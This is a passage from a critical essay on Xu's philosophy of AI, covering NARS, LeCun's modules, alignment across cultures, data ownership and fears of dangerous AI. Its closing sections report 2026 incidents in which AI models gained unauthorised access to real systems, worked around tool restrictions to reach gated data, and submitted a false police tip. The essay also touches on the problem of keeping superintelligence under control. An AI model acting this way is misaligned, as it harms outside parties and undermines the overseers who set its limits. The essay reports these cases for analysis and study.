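| The victory alone, counted as six | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Pooled | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Pooled, with the victory counted as one | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

Xu describes counterexamples as changing the system's confidence in a belief. In Wang's terms, a counterexample lowers the belief's frequency but raises its confidence, because the system now has more evidence.

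Zhang Fei changes his mind only if one battle counts as six cases. Xu's argument depends on this weighting, but the formula does not supply it, because w is an input. Xu explains the weighting by saying that people give more weight to trusted sources, but Zhang Fei saw the result himself rather than hearing about Kongming's talent from a trusted source. If he had begun with a hundred negative cases, even a victory worth six would have raised f only to 0.06.

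NARS could reach the figure by deduction. Suppose Zhang Fei already believes, with c = 0.93, that anyone who destroys a much larger army can command, and is equally confident that Kongming has just done so. The conclusion then has c = 0.86, which is what six positive cases would give. But he would hold the first belief so firmly only because he has spent years at war, so the single case persuades him because of many earlier ones. This is very close to Wu Chengcheng's objection that human "small data" is not small, and it applies to NARS, the system Xu prefers.

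### LeCun's six modules

NARS is not the only design Xu considers. He also discusses a plan by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, who has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-like intelligence. As Xu describes it, the plan has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the surroundings, attending only to what the task requires.
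- A world model fills in what perception has missed and predicts several ways things might develop.
- A cost module works out what an action would cost the system, now and later.
- A planner looks for the actions with the lowest cost.
- A short-term memory keeps track of perceived and predicted states and their costs.
- A controller coordinates the other five.

Xu calls LeCun's plan functionalist in spirit, although LeCun does not. Xu thinks the controller and the cost module presuppose a long-term memory, though no module is labelled as one. He also praises the plan for economising on the system's resources. This is partly a misreading, since LeCun's "cost" mainly means something like discomfort or damage to the agent, not computing time.

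Xu is most interested in the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposes for the world model. JEPA uses the visible part of a scene to predict a rough summary of the hidden part instead of every pixel. Xu compares this with Husserl's account of perception, in which people who see one side of a thing anticipate the others (*Abschattung*). For example, someone who sees a stranger from behind already expects a certain kind of face. Xu counts such expectations as prejudgements, so in his view LeCun's design can form prejudgements.

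Xu objects that JEPA works at too low a level. It deals mostly with images and video, but the beliefs he wants a machine to correct, such as those about a race, need abstract concepts and words. He therefore wants to supplement LeCun's design with NARS, which reasons in abstract terms from the start.

One difficulty with this is that Xu himself says JEPA learns through something like pretraining, from a great many examples of visible and hidden parts. If a functionalist architecture can contain a module trained this way, then the training method is no reason to exclude language models from such an architecture. The other difficulty is that NARS is not a set of separate faculties. Johansson describes it as a unified model in which the same logic and control mechanism handle reasoning, learning, memory and perception. It is a little less unified in practice, since Hammer and Lofthouse, in *OpenNARS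 for Applications*, separate the system's handling of sensation and movement from its reasoning about meanings. Functionalism requires only states with the right causal roles, so Xu could drop the modules, but he would then need another argument for why distinct faculties matter.

NARS fits Xu's wish for machines with their own histories. In *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, Wang defines the truth of a statement by the evidence available to the system, and the meaning of a term by its experienced relations with other terms. The term "commander" would therefore have slightly different meanings in two copies of NARS with different experience.

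### What NARS systems have done

The demonstrations so far are small. Johansson (2024) tested OpenNARS for Applications on three learning tasks, including one in which the rewarded choice changed partway through. In related work he describes in the 2025 paper, the system had to pick the option that matched a sample colour. After one rewarded choice, it formed a specific rule about blue and a general rule about matching any colour, both with f = 1 and c = 0.15. This is impressive for a system with no pretraining, but it falls far short of the Zhang Fei case, since with k = 1 a confidence of 0.15 represents less than a fifth of one piece of evidence. The experimenters also supplied the colours and positions as ready-made symbols, so the system had no images to interpret.

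Johansson trains NARS by operant conditioning, the reinforcement procedure that Skinner made famous. This might surprise Xu, who blames that procedure for the faults of deep learning, but NARS still has a rich inner organisation when trained this way. The more ambitious part of the 2025 paper, about how a machine could learn relations such as "opposite", is purely theoretical and depends on a mechanism that OpenNARS for Applications did not yet have.

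Isaev (2025), in *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning and Causal Explorative System (NARCES)*, reports better evidence of data efficiency. One of the system's two components uses curiosity-driven exploration to learn cause and effect in simple grid worlds. It needed considerably less data than most of the leading reinforcement-learning methods Isaev compared it with, and still earned fairly high rewards. Isaev then ran the combined system on a simulated robot. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* also lists applications of NARS in projects with Cisco and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, both of which combined it with other techniques.

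Language models have meanwhile become good at what Xu says they cannot do. ARC Prize, a non-profit, sets puzzles in which a solver must infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, and its newest set consists of games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Results* shows OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scoring 7.78% on the games in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 scoring 100% in November. The list includes no NARS system, so there is no direct comparison.

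Xu could fairly reply that these models can learn a new game from so little only because of their extensive earlier training, whereas Johansson's system started with almost nothing. Wang could add that he defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, so a high score after that much training does not show much intelligence. These are good reasons to keep studying NARS. But Xu's claim was about which approach can lead to general intelligence, and there a method that works at scale has a large advantage over one that researchers have tried only on small problems.

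### Combining the two

Xu says that AGI can develop healthily only if researchers give up language models, but Wang's own group has not given them up. In *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) propose that a language model should translate English into Narsese, the formal language of NARS, and that NARS should then do the reasoning. They built a set of 1,000 problems for this approach, each requiring one to nine steps. In one, the premises are that Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and the question is whether Jasiah is not innovative. The right answer is "uncertain", because nothing in the premises connects these traits to being innovative.

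The set does not show how well NARS reasons, because Gabriel and Wang kept only the problems that OpenNARS for Applications had answered correctly. It also does not make full use of Wang's logic. The procedure disregards confidence and counts an answer as true if its frequency is at least 0.50 and false if it is at most 0.05, so a claim with evenly divided evidence counts as true. Gabriel and Wang also trained a small language model on the problems, but so far it only picks one of three labels and does not write Narsese.

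They argue for the combination on the grounds that language models reason unreliably, a claim that is harder to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026. A stronger argument is that a formal reasoner leaves a record that people can inspect. At Temple University's *NARS Workshop* (2025), Tangrui Li made the similar point that a model may reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. Li also presented two ways of building Wang's logic into language models.

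Other researchers are adding the long-term memory that Xu finds missing. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a robot controlled by Soar, an older architecture with separate memories for facts, past experiences and skills. The robot gets translations and common-sense knowledge from a language model, then checks them against its information about its situation. Jianwei Wang (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Agent Reasoning with Long-Term Neuro-Symbolic Memory*, gave language-model agents a memory that stores episodes, general facts and logical rules. Accuracy was 4.35% higher on average than with a purely neural memory, and up to 12.5% higher on questions with strict constraints.

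These systems support Xu's criticism of deep learning but weaken the case for his alternative. Explicit memory and rules seem to help, and a system that stores its own past episodes has the beginnings of an individual history. But each system still relies on a language model to handle ordinary language and common sense, which were the hardest problems for rule-based AI. Xu would need to show that including a language model undermines any architecture, and his objections to language models used alone do not show that.

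### Limited chips as a reason to try other routes

Xu also thinks China has a practical reason to pursue a different kind of AI. Western governments restrict the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, so if progress depends on more chips, more data and larger networks, China is competing where it is weakest. Xu therefore wants Chinese researchers to look for AI that can work with limited computing power. He calls this AI of a "new quality", borrowing from the official slogan about "new-quality productive forces". He accepts that DeepSeek has made large models cheaper, but calls this an engineering advance with no philosophical significance.

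The argument gives China a reason to spend some money on alternatives. Research on the scale of Wang's costs very little compared with training a leading model, and would be very valuable if it succeeded. But a shortage of chips does not make NARS more likely to work. NARS is designed to cope with whatever resources it has, but that does not mean it can do with few chips what language models do with many. A shortage is also a reason to make deep learning more efficient, as DeepSeek did. In October 2026 a DeepSeek model scored 5.81% on ARC Prize's games, close to GPT-5.6's score in July, though OpenAI's GPT-6 had reached 99.95% by September. The gap is serious, but no Chinese alternative to deep learning has been shown to close it.

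Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University, also argues that China should not simply copy the American emphasis on data and computing power. According to *Song-Chun Zhu*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he thinks an American-dominated "narrative" presents big data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries cannot overcome, which discourages their companies and draws investment to the United States. Like Xu, he favours small data and modelling human cognition. But he wants China to explore several routes at once, and the evidence supports that policy better than it supports Xu's demand to leave language models behind.

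## Alignment, control of data and the danger from advanced AI

Xu wants machines with their own memories partly because he values differences between people and between cultures. He doubts that a company can give one model values that suit everyone, and he distrusts anyone who gathers everybody's data in one place. He worries much less about machines escaping human control.

### Alignment with whom?

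Engineers often define alignment as building an agent that behaves as its user intends. Xu accepts this definition for a program that plays games. But people with very different values use the same chatbot, and when their intentions conflict, the definition gives engineers no clear goal.

Xu names two approaches to this problem after the Zhou and Qin dynasties. The Zhou kings let local lords run their own lands, while the Qin emperor, who unified China in 221 BC, ruled from the centre. Xu calls DeepSeek Zhou-style because anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further to suit their values. He calls ChatGPT Qin-style because OpenAI keeps the model to itself and decides for everyone what it may say.

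Xu criticises both DeepSeek and OpenAI. People who can retrain DeepSeek can also remove its safety mechanisms, which would let an attacker use it to produce harmful material. OpenAI avoids that risk but imposes one oversimplified set of values on all its users. Xu wants a system that preserves cultural variety and still rejects extremely harmful ideas. He compares this to Aristotle's mean, which depends on the situation and is not a fixed halfway point. He thinks language models cannot find this mean, because pretraining strips words of their original context and because social media have polarised the text that models learn from. As evidence of polarisation, he cites Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections and found that the participants' political views became less polarised.

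The contrast is useful, but it is between two ways of releasing a model, not between China and the United States. Meta published the weights of Llama models in 2023, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Someone who uses DeepSeek through the company's own app gets a centrally run service, and Chinese regulations require such services to uphold "core socialist values". Local control also doesn't put each user in control. An employer that retrains DeepSeek for its staff is like a Zhou lord with his peasants.

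### Prejudgement and prejudice

Xu distinguishes prejudgement (前见) from prejudice (偏见) to decide which views a machine should keep. He takes prejudgement from Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher of interpretation, who held that people can understand something new only through expectations they already have. For example, a reader expects a book to make sense as a whole, guesses at its meaning, and revises the guess when later pages do not fit.

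Xu adds an evolutionary argument. Thinking takes effort, and the anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that the human brain can keep track of only about 150 acquaintances, so people sort strangers by rough labels. These labels can work surprisingly well. Xu cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that German students judged the relative sizes of American cities better than American students did. The Germans assumed that a city they had heard of was bigger than one they had not.

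A made-up example shows how ignorance can help. Suppose a student has heard of fifty out of a hundred cities and must say which city in each pair is bigger. When she recognises only one, she picks it and is right 80% of the time. When she recognises both, she uses what she knows about them and is right 60% of the time. When she recognises neither, she guesses. Overall, she gets about 68% of the pairs right. A student who has heard of all hundred cities can never choose by recognition alone and gets 60%.

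Xu defines a prejudgement as the product of quickly classifying unfamiliar information to save effort. It becomes a prejudice if the person keeps it when new information flatly contradicts it. An aligned machine should use prejudgements to sort information quickly but drop them when experience contradicts them.

Gigerenzer's result does not give Xu's argument enough support. Judging a city's size by its fame works fairly well because people talk more about big cities, but fame is a much worse guide to character. If newspapers report one group's crimes more often than another's, a reader who relies on what comes to mind will save effort but misjudge both groups.

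### Xu's tests of DeepSeek and ChatGPT

Xu tested the two chatbots himself. On 6 March 2025, posing as an unmarried woman, no longer young, who earned 20,000 yuan a month, owned her home, loved dogs and music and was in no hurry to marry, he asked DeepSeek whether she should marry soon, as her parents wished. DeepSeek's answer was that she should put herself first. Her present life was right for her if she woke up each morning looking forward to the day, though she should stay open to change. Xu objects that this advice is Western liberalism and leaves out raising children and a person's duty to help the community continue. He concludes that liberal views dominate Chinese online writing about marriage and that even a Zhou-style model cannot avoid being shaped by its training text.

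One prompt cannot show that DeepSeek leans towards liberalism. Xu's character had already said that she was content and in no hurry, so the model may have been responding to her wishes, which is alignment in the ordinary sense. To test for a lean, Xu would have to ask again as one of the parents, or as a woman who wanted a family, and repeat each version several times. Even if he found a consistent lean, its source would be unclear, because developers also shape a model's advice after pretraining.

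Xu also tested ChatGPT with a line from Liu Qing's novel *The Builders* (《创业史》), in which "a cluster" (一簇) of village girls stands outside a shop. Chinese speakers normally use the measure word 簇 for things that grow or bunch together, such as flowers. Xu suggested to ChatGPT that the word conveys how close the girls are to one another. ChatGPT replied that one could not generalise, because cultures differ in how much personal space people expect. When Xu asked DeepSeek on 27 February 2025, it traced the word to clumps of bamboo and explained how the word gives the girls the freshness of plants. Xu concludes that a ban on cultural bias had left ChatGPT unable to recognise a harmless feature of Chinese culture.

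ChatGPT's answer is bad, but Xu does not say when ChatGPT gave it. Since his 2023 book already covered ChatGPT and measure words, he may have compared an early ChatGPT with a DeepSeek model about two years newer. He also attributes DeepSeek's success to richer Chinese training data, which counts against his larger argument, because if better data can fix the problem, the problem does not lie in the method.

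ChatGPT did better than DeepSeek on a third task, which was to continue a story set at the end of the Han dynasty. DeepSeek made members of a vulnerable group into villains to add suspense, and removed this only after Xu objected. ChatGPT's first draft did not do this.

For more systematic evidence, Xu cites VLStereoSet, a 2022 study of models that match pictures with text, by Kankan Zhou and colleagues at Singapore Management University. In his example, a model may associate delivery workers with being rushed, but if it receives a picture of one politely handing over a parcel, it should describe what is in the picture. Xu reports that most of the models could not disregard such associations.

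This is better evidence than a single chat, since the researchers compared several models on many pictures. But those models were forerunners of today's chatbots, so the result is weak evidence of what a 2026 model would do. The example also confuses describing a picture correctly with revising a general belief. One polite delivery worker does not refute the belief that delivery workers are usually rushed, so a sensible observer would describe the picture correctly and keep the belief. A model that gets the caption wrong has misread the picture, but this does not show whether it would revise the belief after enough polite deliveries, which is the ability Xu's definition is about.

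### Values and counterexamples

The definition works best for factual beliefs, such as Zhang Fei's low opinion of Kongming. It does not help with the marriage question, because no event could refute the view that adults owe their parents grandchildren, or the opposite view. A Confucian and a liberal can agree on all the facts and still disagree about this, so even a machine that revised its beliefs perfectly would have to take a side or decline to.

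A person can also do harm with a belief they would readily give up. An employer might think that people from a certain province are lazy. He would change his mind if he met a few hard workers from there, but he doesn't meet any because he never hires anyone from the province. By Xu's definition he has only a prejudgement, but he still harms the people he turns away. A man who insists against all the evidence that his home town has the best noodles in China counts as prejudiced, though his belief hurts nobody.

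Perhaps for this reason, Xu does not rely on the definition alone. He also lists ideas that an aligned system should reject, including xenophobia, terrorism, separatism and subversion. Separatism and subversion are political offences whose scope is disputed. A Chinese court jailed the writer Liu Xiaobo in 2009 for inciting subversion, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize the following year. Somebody has to decide what goes on the list and make every copy of the model follow it, which is the central control Xu criticises in ChatGPT.

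Xu begins the paper by saying that people first became interested in alignment because almost nobody wants AI to escape its users' control and harm them. He then turns to conflicts among users and does not return to the problem of control. But a machine can fail to do what any of its users want even if people agree on whose values it should follow.

### Who should hold the data?

Xu applies the same two dynastic labels to data in an essay for the Berggruen Institute, *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale*. It opens with Immanuel Kant's hope that constitutional government would bring lasting peace. Xu replies that the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 happened because the warring sides had become too evenly matched to gain from more fighting, whatever their constitutions. He thinks peace in the digital age likewise requires a balance of power over data, and that ordinary people currently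 have almost no such power.

His model of government with little data is the well-field system, which Confucians have long admired. Zhou landowners divided a square of land into nine equal plots, like the character 井 ("well"). Eight families each farmed an outer plot for themselves, and together they farmed the middle one for the lord, who took its harvest as tax. The lord did not have to measure anyone's crop or keep a register of taxpayers. Since the plots were side by side, his share fell automatically when the families had a bad year.

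For this to work, the families must put as much effort into the lord's plot as into their own, which Xu thinks ties of kinship and mutual benefit would encourage. But the *Lüshi Chunqiu*, a Chinese compendium from about 239 BC, observes that people work slowly on shared land because they can hide how little they are doing. A lord who suspected this would want to know what the other eight plots yielded, and would be collecting data again. Historians also doubt that the system ever existed in such a tidy form.

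Qin officials, by contrast, standardised measures, writing and even the width of cart axles, so that little could stay hidden from the state. Xu sees the same ambition in the eleventh-century minister Wang Anshi, whose government pressed farmers to take state loans and so had to find out who needed money. Wang presented the scheme as help for the poor, but it drove many of them into debt.

Xu thinks today's technology companies govern in the Qin style without using force. A developer who trains a system to judge whether a face is handsome, or a remark offensive, builds in someone's values, and users cannot tell whose values they are. Video platforms train people to expect a small reward every twenty or thirty seconds, which leaves them little patience for following an argument. The platforms also reward creators for pleasing strangers rather than their own communities. Xu doubts that Jaroslav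 Hašek, who wrote *The Good Soldier Švejk* in Czech, would find an audience in a market driven by clicks.

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, is meant to restrain such companies. Xu grants that it is useful for now but considers it slow, expensive and purely defensive. His example is the $886.6 million fine that Luxembourg's regulator imposed on Amazon in 2021. Amazon appealed, and a Luxembourg tribunal did not rule until March 2025. Xu would rather make such laws unnecessary with "small dataism", a kind of AI that needs little data and processes it where it is produced. Its main product would be a household robot that cooks, looks after the sick and learns a family's dialect and habits without sending that data to a company. He looks to NARS and LeCun's work for the technology, and cites the expert systems of earlier decades as proof that AI can run on little data, though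 he admits they learned badly.

Needing little data and keeping data at home are separate goals, though the essay treats them as one. A developer can train a model on huge amounts of internet data and then let people run it on their own computers. DeepSeek has published versions of its models small enough for an ordinary computer, and nothing a user types into one has to leave that computer. Most of the privacy Xu wants is therefore available without a new kind of AI. He also argues that big-data systems would be useless on a spaceship like the one in *Star Wars*, because it would lack power, a network and data about unexplored planets. A small downloaded model needs no network and little power, so only the lack of data would be a serious problem.

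Loyalty is a bigger problem. Xu wants the robot to put its master's guidance and interests first, as R2-D2 and C-3PO do in *Star Wars*, and so strengthen heads of families against governments and corporations. But a loyal robot would also serve a violent husband, and it could watch his wife all day without sending any data outside the house. The unmarried woman in Xu's test might find that the family robot agreed with her parents. Xu expects the large number of families to keep any one of them from becoming too powerful, but that would not protect people from their own relatives, and rich families could buy more robots than poor ones.

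A designer could build in limits that no owner can remove. Xu needs something like this if machines are to reject the ideas on his 2025 list. But such limits would give someone outside the family a say in what the robot does, and the GDPR's critics and defenders would again disagree about who that should be.

### Should people fear AI?

Xu discusses dangerous AI most fully in *阐释的偏差* ("Deviations of interpretation"; Xu 2022), an article on science-fiction films published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. He argues that films give the public false ideas about AI, including the idea that a machine could see the whole of human affairs and decide to sacrifice people for a larger plan. His examples are the Red Queen, the program in the *Resident Evil* films that kills innocent people to protect a corporation, and VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot*.

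1. Calculating quickly is different from knowing what to calculate. To predict a missile's path, a computer needs a theory of aerodynamics, which generations of scientists worked out.
2. To see human affairs as a whole, it would need a comparable framework covering every subject.
3. People have no such framework to give it. They do not even agree on the moral principles for deciding whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
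4. AI is human wisdom transferred to a machine, so it cannot rise above the present ceiling of human wisdom.
5. An AI with the Red Queen's overview is therefore far beyond present technology, and nobody needs to worry about its ethics now.

The fourth premise is false in at least one field, since AI systems have now proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove. Even without those results, the argument would have a gap, because a machine can be dangerous without knowing everything if it is better than its opponents at something that matters, such as breaking into computers. Moral disagreement does not remove the danger either, since a machine can act on one contested view as easily as a dictator can.

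A powerful machine with a crude picture of the world may be more dangerous than one that understands it, as Xu's criticism of VIKI illustrates. In his telling, VIKI divides the world's resources by the number of people, finds that there is not enough for everyone, and decides that some must die. He points out that people also produce resources, that ageing populations may shrink, and that humanity consists of nations and families with different interests. These are good objections to VIKI's reasoning, but its mistakes would not stop it from killing people.

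He is similarly calm about autonomous weapons. He argues that even if a drone can fire without human approval, human commanders still choose where it flies and what it may attack. Its main targets would be tanks, guns and radar stations, so he thinks "equipment-destroying robot" would be a fairer name than "killer robot". It would fight for a human army, not for machines against humanity. Xu accepts that such weapons could upset the balance between strong and weak countries, but says the same of hypersonic missiles and many other arms.

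This answers the fear of a robot uprising, but the campaigners he criticises mainly object that no person would judge whether an individual target is a soldier, a civilian or someone trying to surrender. A commander who chose the area and the type of target hours earlier cannot make that judgement. The war in Ukraine has also weakened the point about equipment, because both armies have used cheap drones to hunt individual soldiers. A weapon that always obeys its commander will also carry out inhumane orders, and the loyal robot has the same problem.

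### The incidents of 2026

Xu wrote in 2022 that he could hardly imagine any organisation wanting to develop a weapon completely outside human control. He was probably right about what organisations want, but they can lose control by accident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several of the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests in which they were supposed to attack only practice targets. Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. People had chosen the area and the targets, as Xu says they would with a drone, but they were wrong about where the area ended.

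Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effect on the outside world.

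Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip through a police form while assigned to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam.

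Some of this fits Xu's picture. Anthropic's assessment of the earlier security incidents found that the models kept working on their assigned exercises, did not hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to halt the task. None of them resembled the Red Queen. But when researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that it was more likely to cause real harm and attacked anyway. Xu mentions such failures at the start of his 2025 paper and then leaves them aside. Nobody at Anthropic thought a model should send false murder tips, but the company failed to get the behavior it wanted.

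### Superintelligence at Fudan

In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a Fudan University report led by Yang Qingfeng, some of Xu's colleagues argue that superintelligence is now a real problem rather than an imagined one, and that the main question is whether people can keep overall control (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Xu is not among the report's authors or advisers. Yang and his team reject the assumption that AI will remain a tool and improve smoothly from one level to the next. They borrow the idea of "spheres" from the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who held that people become who they are inside shared spaces, such as the one between a mother and child. In their view, AI creates new spaces of this kind, and the danger develops inside the relationship rather than coming from outside.

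Their main example is a lawsuit against Google. According to the report's Chinese edition, an American man became emotionally attached to the company's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 and killed himself two months later, and his father sued. Because the case involves an ordinary chatbot, it is less relevant to superintelligence than to Xu's 2022 article, where he explained that people readily see a mind in anything slightly human, and that lonely people use such objects as substitutes for company. He treated this as a mistake that films encourage and better information could correct. But this tendency can put people in danger even if the machine feels nothing, and knowing how a chatbot works may not be enough to prevent it.

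The Fudan report is less convincing about what to do. Yang and colleagues propose "intelligent contracts" between people and machines, in which software would check for ethical conflicts, suspend the action and pass the decision to people. This might work well with today's systems, but a superintelligent machine would have to accept the suspension, and people could count on that only if they had already solved the problem of control.

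Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is even more cautious. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published under the motto "Better slow than sorry", he argues for putting safety first. Xu appears to have published nothing on the subject since 2022 except the opening remark in his 2025 paper, so it is unclear whether he still thinks the issue can wait.

Xu wants household robots with general intelligence, built on something like NARS, and he wants them to be loyal. But such a system treats every belief as open to revision, including the belief that its owner deserves obedience, and Xu has not explained what would preserve that belief.
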